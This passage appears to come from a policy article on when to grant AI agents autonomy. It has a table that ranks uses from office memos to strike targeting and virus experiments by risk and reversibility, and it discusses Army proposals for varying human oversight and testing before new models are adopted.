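| Drafting an office memo | Low | Yes | Easily | Hours or days | Deploy now |
| Choosing battery mixtures within fixed safety limits | Low | Usually | Yes, by repeating the measurement | Hours | Deploy now, and check results before publishing |
| Blocking hostile connections to a network | Medium | Mostly | Partly, from logs | Seconds | Test quickly, then allow a few reversible actions |
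| Proposing targets for a strike | Very high | No | With difficulty | Minutes to days | Measure errors first, and keep human review |
| Designing experiments on dangerous viruses | Possibly extreme | Not if a virus escapes | Slowly | Usually months | Wait, and have experts approve each experiment |

Battery research and virus research could use the same agent software and still need opposite decisions about deployment, because a failed battery mixture wastes a sample, while a badly designed virus experiment could start an outbreak. Neither use is usually urgent, but a pandemic could make virus research urgent. Laboratories should therefore test such agents before they need them.

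Lack of time is a good argument for autonomy only if people can undo an autonomous system's mistakes. An agent that blocks a connection for ten minutes can be allowed to act within seconds because an operator can restore the connection. Leaders may have only minutes to respond to a nuclear warning, but a mistaken launch would be so destructive that the short time makes autonomy more dangerous.

The Army is considering its own sorting rule. After the April wargame, Pugh asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation and suggested that the Army might accept more risk in war than in peacetime. Eubank's staff are working on what he calls a "risk acceptance continuum". Accepting more risk in war makes sense if the Army tests agents in peacetime with the permissions they would have in war. Otherwise, commanders would first grant those permissions while an enemy was looking for the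 agents' weaknesses.

Hegseth's 30-day goal for new models doesn't distinguish between low-risk and high-risk uses. An office assistant could switch to a new model within a month at little risk. A system that proposes targets could keep its old model until the new one has passed the same tests. Its users would be some months behind the latest release, but they would know how often their model is wrong.
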